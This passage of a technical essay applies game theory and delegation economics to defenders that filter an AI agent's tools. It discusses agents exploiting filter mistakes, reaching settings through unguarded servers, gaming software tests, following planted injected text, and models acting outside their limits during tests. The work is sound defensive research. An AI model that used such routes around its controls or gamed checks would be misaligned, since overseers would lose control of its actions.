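The adversary's identity also determines how much usefulness the defender can keep. An inherently hostile agent scores at most 3 under Φ* on every task. An outsider does damage only when the agent reads and obeys the planted text. If that happens in one task in 100, and the agent otherwise works properly, the average score under Φ* is 0.99 × 8 + 0.01 × 3 = 7.95. It therefore makes sense for PRISM to plan for the worst case on safety while measuring task success on ordinary tasks.

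When the user is malicious, as in the AgentHarm tests that Wang and colleagues use, the task itself is the attack. The benchmark contains 176 harmful instructions and 176 harmless ones, and the same tool can serve both. Equation 1 still applies if the defender can tell which actions would lead to an unsafe state. PRISM offers less protection here because it chooses tools based on the task description and tries to keep the task possible. If a user openly asks for something harmful, PRISM could therefore provide the tools needed to do it.

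## When can an agent do its task well with fewer actions?

A perfect optimiser never does better with fewer actions, for the same reason as in the game with a shared payoff. It does equally well only if at least one optimal action remains available. In a long task, a whole optimal plan must remain available, including its responses to anything that may go wrong.

Let V(F) be the highest total reward that the agent can expect when the defender offers the sets F. The loss from restricting the agent then has two parts:

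V(A) − V(F) = [V(A) − V(Φ*)] + [V(Φ*) − V(F)]

The difference V(A) − V(Φ*) is the *price of safety*, which is what the agent loses when the defender removes exactly the actions that equation 1 forbids. The difference V(Φ*) − V(F) is the *price of over-filtering*, which is what the agent loses when the defender removes safe actions as well.

In the firewall example, V(A) is 10, from disabling the firewall, and V(Φ*) is 8, from opening the port. Suppose both actions belong to one tool, manage_firewall, and the defender can only remove whole tools. Without manage_firewall, the agent can only report the obstacle, which earns 3. The price of safety is 10 − 8 = 2, and the price of over-filtering is 8 − 3 = 5.

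A more precise defender could recover the 5, but no defender that enforces equation 1 can recover the 2. A designer could reduce the 2 only by giving the agent a better safe action, such as a faster way to open a port.

The price of over-filtering can also be negative if the defender fails to filter out a dangerous action. If the defender offered the agent both disabling the firewall and reporting, the agent could earn 10, which is 2 more than Φ* allows. A test that measured only task success would rate this faulty defender above an exact one.

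Wang and colleagues expect a restricted agent to remain useful. This assumes that a safe route to the goal exists, that the filter separates harmful from harmless uses of the same tool, and that the agent finds the best action still allowed and plans with future restrictions in mind.

### A safe route to the goal

In one PowerSeeking Bench task, the user wants an urgent security patch installed in a folder that the user's account has no permission to change. If the goal is a patched application, the agent can achieve it only by bypassing that restriction. An exact defender would prevent this, and the application would stay unpatched.

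The benchmark instead counts it as success when the agent accepts the limit and takes a step such as reporting the problem or asking a person for authorization, so the agent has a safe way to succeed. How useful a restricted agent appears therefore depends partly on whether the scoring rewards fulfilling the user's literal request or responding to it responsibly.

### Harmful and harmless uses of one tool

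A defender that filters whole tools, as SafeMCP does, is fully safe only if it drops every tool with even one harmful call, whereas one that filters individual calls can offer exactly Φ*.

In the sample with the Ethereum account, SafeMCP withholds the email tool so that the agent can't send out the private key. If emailing the key is dangerous no matter who receives it, safety requires blocking that email. But withholding the tool also blocks harmless messages, such as a confirmation that the account exists, and this is over-filtering.

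One remedy is to split the tool. If the server offers open_port and disable_firewall separately, a defender that filters whole tools can reproduce Φ* in the firewall example. This works when the designer can say in advance which inputs are harmful. But whether an email is harmful may depend on its text, which nobody knows until the agent has written it. In that case the defender has to leave the email tool on the list and check each call, so that it can refuse the email with the key and allow the confirmation. Preventing the leak then depends on a single check, whereas an agent without the email tool can't attempt the leak.

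### Finding the best remaining action

Equation 2 assumes that an agent which loses its preferred action moves straight to the next best one. This sometimes happens, as Luo and colleagues found when they had agents look for a failed software release. Agents without the tool for running commands read copies of the logs in cloud storage instead and still finished the job. But in SafeMCP's party example, the agent that couldn't grant access to guests started revoking it.

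An agent may also fail to notice the alternative. Suppose that, when it can't disable the firewall, the agent thinks of opening the port 60% of the time and otherwise files a report. Its average reward is 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 3 = 6, although V(Φ*) is still 8. A better agent would earn the missing 2 under the same restrictions, so the gap is neither a price of safety nor a price of over-filtering.

### Planning around tools that will disappear

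A restriction can also interrupt an agent partway through a plan. Suppose the agent has time for two actions and must first log in to an account. The administrator's account can disable the firewall, and the network operator's account can open a port. Either account can report the obstacle. The rewards are still 10, 8 and 3, but the agent receives them one step later, so with γ = 0.9 they are worth 9, 7.2 and 2.7 at the start.

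Equation 1 allows both logins, because neither causes a breach and the agent can still file a report afterwards. Once the agent is in the administrator's account, the defender withdraws the action that disables the firewall.

| First action | Value if every action stayed available | Value under the restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| log in as administrator | 9 | 2.7 |
| log in as operator | 7.2 | 7.2 |

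An agent that ignores the defender logs in as administrator because it expects to get 9, compared with 7.2 as operator. It then finds that the action it planned to take is unavailable and files a report, worth 2.7. An agent that expects the restriction logs in as operator and gets 7.2. The price of safety is 9 − 7.2 = 1.8. The price of over-filtering is zero, since the defender offered exactly Φ* at both steps. The first agent loses a further 7.2 − 2.7 = 4.5 because it didn't plan for the restriction.

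With more time, the agent could log out, log in as operator and open the port with its fourth action. That is worth 0.9³ × 8 = 5.8, so the mistake would lose only 1.4. Dead ends therefore do the most harm when the agent can't undo its steps, for example after it has used up its budget.

The defender's commitment, Φ, is a rule for every state, so an agent shown the whole rule would identify the administrator's account as a dead end. But SafeMCP shows its agent only the current tool list. A defender could put a warning in the login tool's description. It could also withhold the administrator login, even though that login is safe. Withholding it would raise the short-sighted agent's result from 2.7 to 7.2 without lowering a good planner's result.

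### Useful social laws

Equation 1 does not require that the goal stay within reach, but some 1990s research on groups of agents does. *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) studies restrictions that a designer sets before the agents start work, and applies them to mobile robots. A *social law* forbids certain actions in certain situations. It is useful if every agent can still reach its goals when all of them obey.

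Suppose two robots share a corridor wide enough for both. If each may drive anywhere, neither can be sure of getting through. A rule to keep right takes away half the corridor from each robot and guarantees that both can pass. This is consistent with the result about perfect optimisers, because each robot benefits from the restriction on the other and not from its own. Since the designer fixes the rule in advance, the robots can also take it into account when they plan.

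Useful laws are hard to find. Equation 1 covers each action separately, but a ban that clears one agent's path may block another's, so the designer has to consider combinations of bans. Shoham and Tennenholtz prove that the general problem is NP-complete. A designer can therefore check a proposed law fairly quickly, but no known method finds a useful law efficiently in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists. Efficient methods do exist for some special cases.

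There may also be several useful laws. For example, a rule to keep left works as well as a rule to keep right. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (1998), in *Minimal Social Laws*, prefer a useful law that constrains the agents as little as possible, because it leaves them the most room to adapt when their abilities or goals change. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (2000) add simplicity as a criterion. Φ* is minimal in a similar sense, as it removes only unsafe actions, but it may not be useful, because it could leave an agent with nothing to do except report.

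Tennenholtz (1998) points out that the theory assumes agents obey its laws, although agents from different designers may have reasons to break them. A defender that controls the tools doesn't need this assumption. It could use the theory's test of usefulness by checking, before a task begins, that the actions it plans to allow include a way to reach the goal.

### Why fewer actions can help an agent that makes mistakes

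Real agents choose imperfectly, and a shorter list of actions can reduce their mistakes. In a common model, the probability of choosing each action is proportional to e^(Q/2), so the agent favors better actions but sometimes picks a bad one. Dividing Q by a smaller positive number models a more reliable agent.

Suppose one action is worth 8 and all the others are worth 0. The good action has weight exp(4), or about 54.6, and each worthless one has weight 1. With 20 worthless actions, the agent chooses the good action with probability 54.6/74.6, or about 73%.

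| Worthless actions on the list | Agent using exp(Q/2) | More reliable agent using exp(Q) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 73% | 99.3% |
| 2 | 96% | 99.9% |

Removing 18 worthless actions raises the weaker agent's average reward from 5.9 to 7.7 without changing V, but the more reliable agent gains almost nothing.

But the shorter list has to contain the good action. If the filter drops that action more than 24% of the time, the weaker agent does better with the full list. For the more reliable agent, the limit is only 0.6%, so a filter that helps the weaker agent can make the more reliable one do worse.

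Which actions are removed also matters. Suppose the list also includes a worthless action that the weaker agent mistakes for one worth 7. With this action and the 20 other worthless ones available, the agent chooses correctly 51% of the time. Removing the other 20 raises the figure to 62%, but removing only the misjudged action raises it to 73%.

In their method for predicting whether a task will succeed with a given set of tools, Luo and colleagues assume that extra tools never hurt. They acknowledge that this assumption sometimes fails, because more tools give the agent more ways to choose badly.

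### What happens when language models see fewer tools

Language models choose tools less accurately from long lists. In *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026), the share of correct choices on the ToolBench benchmark fell from 92.4% with 15 tools to 78.2% with 640. Long lists also take more computation, because the model has to read every tool's description. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) cites a case where 58 tools took up about 55,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes.

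But a short list may leave out the right tool. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 120 requests, each with one correct tool among 370. A keyword search ranked the tools, and the model had to pick one from those at the top. For the middle row of the table, a small learned program decided how many tools to show for each request.

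| Tools shown | Right tool on the list | Model picks it if it is there | Right choice overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.0% | 100% | 65.0% |
| 2.2 on average | 76.9% | 93.1% | 71.7% |
| 5 | 84.2% | 87.1% | 73.3% |

The model chose more accurately from the shorter, variable-length lists than from lists of five tools (93.1% against 87.1%), but made slightly fewer correct choices overall (86 against 88). The accuracy gap probably overstates the benefit, because each percentage covers only the requests where the right tool was on the list, and for short lists these are mostly the easy ones. The keyword search ranked the right tool first for 78 requests, so every list included it. On those, the model scored 96.2% with the variable-length lists and 94.9% with lists of five, a difference of about one request. On the 23 requests where the right tool ranked second to fifth, the model chose correctly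 about 48% of the time with the variable-length lists and 61% with lists of five.

How a filter selects tools can matter more than how many it shows. In *ToolChoiceConfusion*, Babu and Iyer (2026) gave four models 102 tasks involving calendars, email and files, with 100 invented tools. Each tool had a label listing the information it needs and produces. To move a dentist's appointment, for example, the update tool needs the appointment's ID, which the search tool produces. Their method finds the shortest chain of tools that reaches the goal and shows the model only the next tool in that chain.

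| Tools shown at each step | Average number | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| all tools | 100 | 83% |
| ten best keyword matches | 10 | 72% |
| five best keyword matches | 5 | 61% |
| every tool whose inputs are available | 5.7 | 65% |
| all tools in the shortest chain | 1.9 | 99% |
| next tool in the shortest chain | 1 | 99% |

The keyword filters did worse than no filter. The 99% in the last row is weak evidence about the model's judgement, because the filter left only one tool and the model just had to fill in the inputs. The filter also had exact descriptions of the tools and goals, and the tools returned prepared results. Babu and Iyer warn that if a real tool failed, the agent might need another one that the filter had hidden. The benefit varied by model. Claude 3.5 Haiku went from 48% to 94%, but Claude Sonnet 4 completed every task even with all 100 tools.

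*TRACER* (Kher, DK and colleagues, 2026) found a similar difference between a larger and a smaller model. Its filter uses records of successful tasks to predict which tools are likely to come next. It showed GPT-5.4 five of 128 customer-service tools at a time and raised the share of correct choices from 57.2% to 61.9%. In that test, the researchers replaced each wrong call with the correct one before the next step, so errors couldn't build up.

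When GPT-5.4's earlier choices affected what it faced next, it completed 58.3% of requests with the filter keeping 23% of the tools, the best list length for that set, and 58.2% with all of them. It did worse with the filter in eight of twelve tests, which covered three sets of tools at four list lengths each. One early mistake could lead to a situation that the records didn't cover, where the filter's predictions were much poorer. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini gained between 13.7 and 15.2 percentage points with the filter on the set of 128 tools.

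The filter improved single choices partly by removing tools that the model might wrongly pick. At 315 steps, the right choice was one of five specialised tools, such as one that adds a gift message. GPT-5.4 instead picked a general tool for looking up orders at 36.4% of these steps with the full list, and at 16.4% with the filter. In another case, a customer asked for a return label and the model tried to start the return. The filter was built for accuracy, but here it also prevented an unwanted action by hiding the tool for starting returns, and the model chose the one for labels.

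Removing tools that are merely useless may have little effect. In *Eta Given Delta* (2026), GPT-5.3-Codex solved 8 of 25 troubleshooting tasks with three sets of tools, 9 after the researchers removed the two unhelpful sets, and 6 after they removed the helpful set as well. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

The filters that raised accuracy in these experiments chose tools by what the task needed next. Φ* keeps every harmless tool, even those the task doesn't need, so a safety filter may barely shorten the list. Suppose the weaker agent from the earlier example has one action worth 8 and 99 worthless ones, five of them dangerous. Removing those five raises its chance of choosing the useful action only from 36% to 37%. The gain is larger if the dangerous actions are also tempting, as disabling the firewall is. Otherwise, a larger gain requires removing harmless tools too,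 so the defender has to know which tools the task needs.

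## How much freedom should the defender leave when the agent knows more?

In Wang and colleagues' model, the defender and the agent use the same transition probabilities, but a real agent may know more than the defender. It has read the user's messages and perhaps the network's documentation, while the defender may have seen only the tool calls.

Suppose that in nine networks out of ten, a second firewall makes the first one redundant. The agent knows which kind of network it is on, but the defender knows only the proportions. Disabling the first firewall still earns 10 and opening a port earns 8. A breach still causes a loss of 100, but now happens only where there is no second firewall. The table shows the average task reward minus the average loss from breaches.

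| Agent | Firewall tool allowed | Firewall tool removed |
|---|---|---|
| Weighs a breach as the defender does | 9.8 | 8 |
| Cares only about the task | 0 | 8 |

An agent that shares the defender's concern disables the firewall when this is harmless and opens a port when it isn't. An agent that cares only about the task always disables the firewall. The defender should therefore leave the tool available to the first agent but not the second, but equation 1 doesn't distinguish between them. Given what the defender knows, disabling the firewall has a 10% chance of causing a breach, so the defender removes the tool in both cases.

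If the defender also knew which networks had a second firewall, it would allow the tool only on those, and either agent would score 9.8. Wang and colleagues' model gives the defender this knowledge, so the defender never has to decide how far to trust the agent. Economists have studied that decision since the 1970s as the *delegation problem*.

### The delegation problem

*Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) studies a principal, such as a chief executive, who leaves a decision to an agent, such as a manager, who knows more but wants something slightly different. The paper assumes that the principal can't promise payments that depend on the decision. It can only commit to a set of permitted decisions, from which the agent picks its favourite. The game between the defender and the AI agent has the same structure, and payment isn't an option there either. The theory adds the agent's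 private knowledge, so any restriction might rule out a decision that the agent knows would be better for the principal.

In *Benefiting from Bias*, Ball and Gao (2023) trace the problem to Bengt Holmström, who in 1977 solved what became the standard example. In a version for AI agents, the agent decides how much computing time to use on a job. The defender wants it to use θ, the right amount for the job, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The agent learns θ from the job's files, while the defender knows only that every value in that range is equally likely. The agent wants to use θ + b, where b is positive because extra time makes its work easier. Each player's loss is the squared difference between the time used and the time that player wants.

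With full freedom, the agent overspends by b on every job, so the defender's loss is b², or 0.040 when b is 0.2. The defender could instead fix the amount at 1/2 for every job. This removes the bias but makes no use of the agent's knowledge, and the average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083.

A cap c does better than either. The agent spends θ + b if this is below the cap and c otherwise, so the defender's expected loss is

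L(c) = b²(c − b) + ∫ (c − θ)² dθ, with θ running from c − b to 1

The b²(c − b) covers the jobs where the cap makes no difference, and the integral covers the rest. Working out the integral gives

L(c) = b²(c − b) + [b³ + (1 − c)³]/3

and the derivative with respect to c is b² − (1 − c)². It is negative when the cap is below 1 − b and positive when it is above, so the best cap is

c = 1 − b

For b = 0.2, the cap is 0.8 and the expected loss is b² − (4/3)b³ ≈ 0.029. The cap limits the agent on jobs where θ is above 0.6. The average θ among those jobs is 0.8, which is the amount the defender would choose if it knew only that the agent had hit the cap.

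Holmström proved that no other set of permitted amounts does better in this example. For instance, if the defender forbids amounts between 0.4 and 0.6, an agent that wanted 0.45 picks 0.4 and one that wanted 0.55 picks 0.6. The agent rounds up as often as down, so its choices become less precise while its average bias stays the same. The expected loss on these jobs rises from 0.040 to 0.043.

When the bias varies from job to job, a single range may no longer be best. According to Ball and Gao, Nahum Melumad and Toshiyuki Shibano showed in 1991 that it remains best if the bias doesn't depend too strongly on θ. If the dependence is strong enough, the principal should offer just two options.

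### Closer goals justify more freedom

The best cap falls as the bias grows:

| Bias b | Best cap | Loss with full freedom | Loss with best cap | Loss with one fixed amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.010 | 0.009 | 0.083 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.040 | 0.029 | 0.083 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.160 | 0.075 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

When b reaches 1/2, the agent wants to spend at least 1/2 on every job, so it always spends the full cap and the defender might as well fix the amount itself. The formula therefore holds only for b up to 1/2, and above that the defender should ignore the agent's knowledge.

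The defender should also set tighter limits when it has a better world model, and looser ones when the agent is better aligned. For example, if the defender can narrow θ down to a range of width 0.3, it should leave an agent with a bias of 0.2 no choice, because fixing the amount at the middle of that range results in a loss of only 0.3²/12 = 0.0075.

These losses are averages, and the defender accepts a small overspend on most jobs. This approach suits catastrophes poorly, and equation 1 forbids them outright. The defender can combine the two approaches by first removing every action that could lead to an unsafe state, then using caps to limit lesser harms such as wasted money.

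Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, find that the range of decisions matters too. They prove that a person willing to hand an AI system every decision must, on learning its beliefs and goals, agree with how it ranks the options. Handing over only a narrow class of decisions requires much less agreement. In one of their examples, a person thinks there is a 50% chance of rain. An agent says 60% on the days when it will rain and 40% on the days when it won't. The person does at least as well by letting this agent decide whether to buy a ticket that pays 1 if it rains, whatever the ticket costs. At a price of 0.9, however, the agent turns down tickets that she would buy if she knew its forecast, because a forecast of 60% means it will rain. She therefore shouldn't trust it with every decision. This agent has the right goals and too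 little confidence, but Herrmann and colleagues argue that the same holds for agents with different goals. This supports setting the limits separately for each kind of task.

### When the agent has to find out first

The rule that closer goals justify more freedom assumes that the agent already knows θ. If it has to find out θ, for example by reading long logs, it may not make the effort.

Suppose the agent has no bias and can learn θ by reading the logs, but doing so adds 0.09 to its loss. If it doesn't read them, it picks 1/2 and expects a loss of 0.083, so reading them isn't worthwhile. Now suppose the defender forbids everything between 0.3 and 0.7. Without reading the logs, the agent has to pick 0.3 or 0.7 and expects a loss of 0.123. If it reads them, its expected loss before the added 0.09 is only 0.005, which comes from jobs where the right amount falls in the gap. The difference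 is more than 0.09, so the agent reads the logs, and the defender's loss falls from 0.083 to 0.005. The gap that did harm in the standard example is useful here because it removes the agent's easy default of 1/2. Equation 1 would never create this gap, since it removes only dangerous actions.

Ball and Gao show that a small bias can even help the principal. The decision the agent would make without investigating then differs from the one the principal would make, so the principal loses less by forbidding the agent's default. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (Ilinov, Matveenko and colleagues, 2022) reaches a similar conclusion for differences of opinion. For example, suppose a president who is 80% sure that policy R is right has to choose an expert. Everyone gains 1 if the expert picks the right policy, and investigating lowers the expert's payoff by 0.3. An expert who shares the president's opinion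 expects 0.8 without investigating and 0.7 with it, so he picks R without investigating. An undecided expert expects only 0.5 without investigating, so he investigates and always picks the right policy. In the paper's full model, the best expert is less certain than the president but leans the same way.

### Options that the defender can't see

In the standard example, every amount of computing time is always possible, but often only the agent knows which options are possible. *A Model of Delegated Project Choice* (Armstrong and Vickers, 2010) models this case. The principal decides which projects to permit and can check the project the agent chooses, but doesn't know which others the agent could have chosen.

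For example, an AI agent might draft ten repairs for a faulty program and submit one. Suppose the defender can score the submitted repair from 0 to 1 but never sees the other nine. If the defender accepts any score, the agent will submit the repair it prefers, but if the defender accepts only very high scores, none of the ten may qualify.

Kleinberg and Kleinberg (2018), in *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search*, compare the result with what the principal would get by choosing among the same candidates itself. They prove that a simple threshold on the principal's own score secures at least half of that value on average, under these conditions:

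- The agent draws a known number of candidates, independently and from the same distribution.
- No candidate has a negative value for either side, and a rejected proposal is worth zero to both.
- The principal can measure its own value for the proposal it receives, and knows how such values are distributed.

The defender doesn't need to know what the agent wants. The paper's proof uses results about gamblers who see a series of prizes and must decide when to stop, but a short argument gives the idea. If the defender sets the threshold T so that the best of the ten repairs beats it half the time, it gets T half the time, which contributes T/2 on average, plus the accepted repair's excess over T. Whenever a repair beats T, there is at least a 50% chance that no other repair does, and then the agent has to submit that one. The expected excess is therefore at least half the sum of all ten repairs'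 expected excesses. Since the best repair can't exceed T by more than the sum of the excesses, the defender gets at least half of the best repair's expected value.

Suppose, for example, that all scores between 0 and 1 are equally likely. The table gives the defender's average score for an agent whose preferences are unrelated to the score and for one that prefers low scores.

| Rule | Unrelated preferences | Opposed preferences |
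|---|---|---|
| Accept anything | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| Accept scores above 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Accept scores above 0.933 (the threshold T) | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Defender sees all ten and chooses | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The threshold from the proof protects against the worst case, but here it does slightly worse than accepting anything from an agent with unrelated preferences. A defender can do much better by using what it knows about the scores. With a threshold of 0.72, it gets 85% of the best achievable value even from an agent that wants the opposite of what the defender wants.

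Kleinberg and Kleinberg also show that the guaranteed share rises to 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, when the two sides' values are independent and vary continuously. If the principal can also see how much the agent values its proposal, the share approaches 74.5% as the number of candidates grows, because the principal can then demand a higher score for proposals the agent especially likes.

The condition most likely to fail for an AI agent is that the defender can measure the proposal's value. If the defender scores proposals with software tests, and the agent can write a patch that passes them without fixing the program, then a high threshold guarantees a high test score but not a working fix.

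All these results also assume that the defender sticks to its rule. *Full Discretion is Inevitable* (RAND Journal of Economics) studies a principal that sets new restrictions in each period and can't commit to future ones. The agent can stay silent and wait, and if it is patient enough, the principal ends up allowing everything. A defender that updates its tool list after every call should therefore not loosen the list just because the agent has stopped making progress.

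### Guardrails and honest requests

In Dube's *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (2026), the user is now the principal and describes what it wants to a *proxy*, such as a language-model agent, which acts for it. Dube asks when an honest description gets the user the best result.

An action is reachable if some description, honest or not, leads the proxy to take it. Let a* be the reachable action that is best for the user, and assume that there is only one. A guardrail replaces some of the proxy's actions with other reachable ones. Dube calls it

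- binding if an honest description doesn't lead to a*,
- truthful if no false description gets the user a better result than an honest one, and
- capability-preserving if some description still leads to a*.

Dube proves that no guardrail can be truthful, capability-preserving and binding at once. Suppose a guardrail is truthful and capability-preserving. Some description still leads to a* because the guardrail preserves capability, and an honest description must do at least as well because the guardrail is truthful. No other reachable action is as good as a*, so the honest description also leads to a*, and the guardrail isn't binding.

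"Binding" has an unusually broad meaning here, since it includes a guardrail that changes nothing if the proxy was already missing a*. If the user's best action is still available but an honest request doesn't get it, a dishonest request does. This follows almost directly from the definitions, but it describes a real incentive to mislead a guarded system.

Dube's main example is an auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. A user values an item at 200, and a rival bids anything from 0 to 300 with equal probability. The best bid is 100, which gives an expected profit of 33.3. A guardrail leaves the first 40 of any bid unchanged and reduces the rest to 40% of its size, so a bid of 100 becomes 64 and the expected profit falls to 29.0. If the user claims the item is worth 375, the proxy bids about 188, the guardrail reduces this to about 99, and the user recovers nearly all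 of the loss. A hard limit of 40 removes the incentive to lie, because no claim can raise the bid above 40, but it lowers the expected profit to 21.3.

Dube tested the softer guardrail on 25 language models, and exaggerating the value helped with every one. This is weak evidence about real safety measures because Dube did not tell the models about the guardrail. Also, 17 of them bid half the stated value up to a limit, so the result follows from arithmetic.

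In a further test of filtering, Dube found that five models used a list of permitted bids more reliably than an explanation of how their bids would be reduced. When the list included the best bid, four models picked it, so their users had no reason to lie. When Dube instead explained the formula that would reduce their bids, only Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 adjusted well. The other three overcorrected and did worse than when they weren't told the formula.

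### Does the theorem rule out a filter for unsafe actions?

The theorem doesn't rule out a defender removing exactly the unsafe actions. Dube proves that honesty remains the user's best policy if the proxy picks whatever is best for the user from a fixed allowed set. Equation 2 describes this way of choosing if the reward matches what the user wants.

In the original firewall example, if the user wants to avoid a breach, the best action is to open the port. The filter allows that action and the agent takes it, so the guardrail isn't binding. If the user cares only about the task, the best action is to disable the firewall. The filter permanently removes that action, and the resulting loss of capability, in Dube's sense, is the "price of safety" from the last section, but no false description would help.

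The next table compares this filter with two other defences for a user who cares only about the task. With no guardrail, the user would get 10.

| Defence | Honest request gets | Best request gets | Capability lost | Gain from a better-aimed request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove exactly the unsafe actions | 8 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Block the firewall call and end the task | 0 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Remove the firewall tool unless the user says that the network is a test system | 8 | 10 | 0 | 2 |

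In each row, the last two columns add up to the amount by which the honest request falls short of 10. Dube calls this a conservation law because a designer can shift the loss between the two columns but can't remove it without changing what an honest request gets.

Blocking can give the user a reason to reword an honest request. If the user asks for the service to be reachable, the agent tries to disable the firewall, and blocking ends the task. The agent would have opened a port if the user had asked for that instead. With filtering, the agent opens the port in response to the original request.

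The last row again involves private knowledge. The defender can't tell whether it is dealing with a test system, so it relies on what the user says, and a user who lies can get the firewall disabled on a live network. PRISM, which assigns tools according to the task description, could create a similar incentive to lie. Dube's guarantee of honesty holds only if the allowed set doesn't change with what the user says. A defender that lacks facts it needs should therefore get them from a source that neither the user nor the agent can alter, such as its own scan of the network.

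## What happens when the defender's forecast is wrong or the agent does not respond as assumed?

Equation 1 protects against every kind of agent only if the defender knows exactly where each action leads. A defender that has to predict this can mistakenly allow an unsafe action or remove a safe one. How much harm either error does depends on the agent.

Suppose the defender allows 20 actions, mistakenly including one that would cause a breach. A task-seeking agent, which cares only about the task, takes this action only if it looks best for the task. If an action's danger is unrelated to its usefulness, each of the 20 is equally likely to look best, so the agent causes a breach 5% of the time. A hostile agent that recognises the dangerous action takes it every time. If each breach causes a loss of 100, the average loss is 5 with the task-seeking agent and 100 with the hostile one. An agent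 that recognises the danger and cares about it as much as the defender does avoids the action. When the filter is imperfect, safety therefore also depends on the agent's cooperation.

The 5% may be much too low, because dangerous actions are often shortcuts. If the action the defender missed is the quickest way to finish the task, the task-seeking agent also takes it every time.

A hostile agent can exploit more of the defender's mistakes than a task-seeking agent can. Suppose a state has 20 dangerous actions, and the filter misses each with probability 1%, independently of the others. The hostile agent can cause a breach if the filter misses any of them, which has a probability of 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. If only one of the 20 serves the task better than the best safe action, the task-seeking agent causes a breach only when the filter misses that one, which happens 1% of the time. Both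 figures are for a single step, and the risk accumulates over a long task.

Removing a safe action usually just makes the agent less useful, but it can also make the agent more inclined to take a dangerous action that the defender missed. The next table shows each agent's choice and the resulting score (task reward minus breach loss) in the firewall example, with a reward of 7 instead of 10 for disabling the firewall.

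| Filter's error | Task-seeking agent | Hostile agent |
|---|---|---|
| none | open port, 8 | report, 3 |
| removes the port | report, 3 | report, 3 |
| leaves in the firewall action | open port, 8 | disable firewall, −93 |
| both errors | disable firewall, −93 | disable firewall, −93 |

The task-seeking agent has no reason to take the dangerous action of disabling the firewall while the port is available, but this becomes its best option when the filter also removes the port.

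Removing an action needlessly can itself cause harm. Suppose a database is due to be deleted in an hour, and the defender withholds the scheduling tool because the agent could also use it to order deletions. The agent then can't cancel the pending deletion.

### Several guests named Jason

Wang and colleagues describe a case where SafeMCP's filter misses a danger that its second check then catches. The agent has to email a door's access history to the property manager, Jason, and starts by searching the guest records for that name. SafeMCP predicts that the search will return two Jasons who are easy to tell apart. It labels the next state safe and withholds nothing.

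The real search returns several similar records with ambiguous email addresses. The agent picks one address and tries to send the history there. SafeMCP now predicts that private information would go to an uncertain recipient, labels the result unsafe and blocks the call.

The second check did better because the task history by then included the real search results, and the call named a recipient. But the same learned model makes both judgements, so if it did not learn in training that similar names are a risk, it could miss the problem both times. Better information also doesn't always arrive in time. If the search had returned only one Jason, and he was a party guest rather than the property manager, the results would not have looked ambiguous.

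The chance that a danger gets past both layers is

P(both miss) = P(filter misses) × P(check misses, given that the filter missed)

Suppose each layer alone misses 10% of dangers. If their errors are independent, the two together miss 1%. If the check misses half of what gets past the filter, they miss 5%. If it misses everything the filter misses, they miss 10%, so the second layer adds nothing. The Jason case shows that the check can catch a danger that the filter misses, but one case isn't enough to estimate how often that happens.

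A check that doesn't use the world model would fail for different reasons. For example, a fixed rule could allow the agent to send access histories only to addresses the user has supplied. It would block the email in the Jason case without predicting anything, but it would also block an email to a correct address the agent had found itself.

### Actions that the defender never offered

Even with a perfect forecast, the defender must be able to enforce its limits. The model assumes that the agent can't take an action the defender doesn't offer. Let E(s) be the set of actions the agent can actually carry out in state s. The model treats E(s) and Φ(s) as the same set, but safety requires every action in E(s) to be in Φ*(s).

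No step in SafeMCP's Algorithm 1 checks whether the agent's chosen tool was on the list it received. If the agent calls a withheld tool, SafeMCP predicts the outcome as it would for any other call and blocks the call only if it labels that outcome unsafe. Mislabeling the outcome as safe would let the call through, even though the filter had already classified the tool as dangerous. The server could prevent this by refusing all calls to withheld tools, as a binding commitment requires. This check requires no prediction, so errors in the world model wouldn't affect it.

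But it covers only calls that pass through the server. If the agent can also change the same settings through a second server or an account of its own, E(s) is larger than the defender thinks. A hostile agent would look for such a route, and a task-seeking agent might use one if it were the quickest. The cooperative model assumes that the agent neither looks for such a route nor uses one.

*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models have acted outside their intended limits during tests. The company found that it had relied mainly on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It has since called for several more, including explicit limits in the agent's instructions, checks before each test that the environment is sealed, and monitors that can stop an agent while it is acting.

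Anthropic also advises testers to confirm that a task is possible before they set it, because an agent that can't complete its task often looks for other ways, which may be outside the permitted scope. A defender therefore has another reason not to remove safe actions. If it removes every legitimate way to finish the task, it has to rely more on enforcement.

### Responses that are only nearly best

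Equation 2 also assumes that the agent chooses its exact best response. When two actions are almost equally good for the agent, a small misjudgement can change its choice, and a small error in the defender's estimate of the agent's payoffs can make the defender predict the wrong action.

Gan, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria*, have the leader allow for such errors whatever their cause. They assume that the follower may choose any response worth less than δ below its best one. The leader then plans for whichever of these responses is worst for itself. Let u(a) be the agent's payoff and v(a) the defender's. For an allowed set F, the possible responses are

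BR_δ(F) = {a in F | u(a) > [max over a′ in F of u(a′)] − δ}

and the defender chooses the F that gives the highest value of

min over a in BR_δ(F) of v(a)

Suppose the manage_firewall tool from earlier can open the port for a reward of 8 or disable the firewall for 7.9. Reporting still earns 3, and a breach still carries a penalty of 100. The table gives the defender's payoff, scored as before, with δ = 0.2.

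| Allowed actions | Agent's best response | Worst response within 0.2 of the best | Worst response of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| open port, disable firewall, report | 8 | −92.1 | −92.1 |
| report | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| open port, report | 8 | 8 | 3 |

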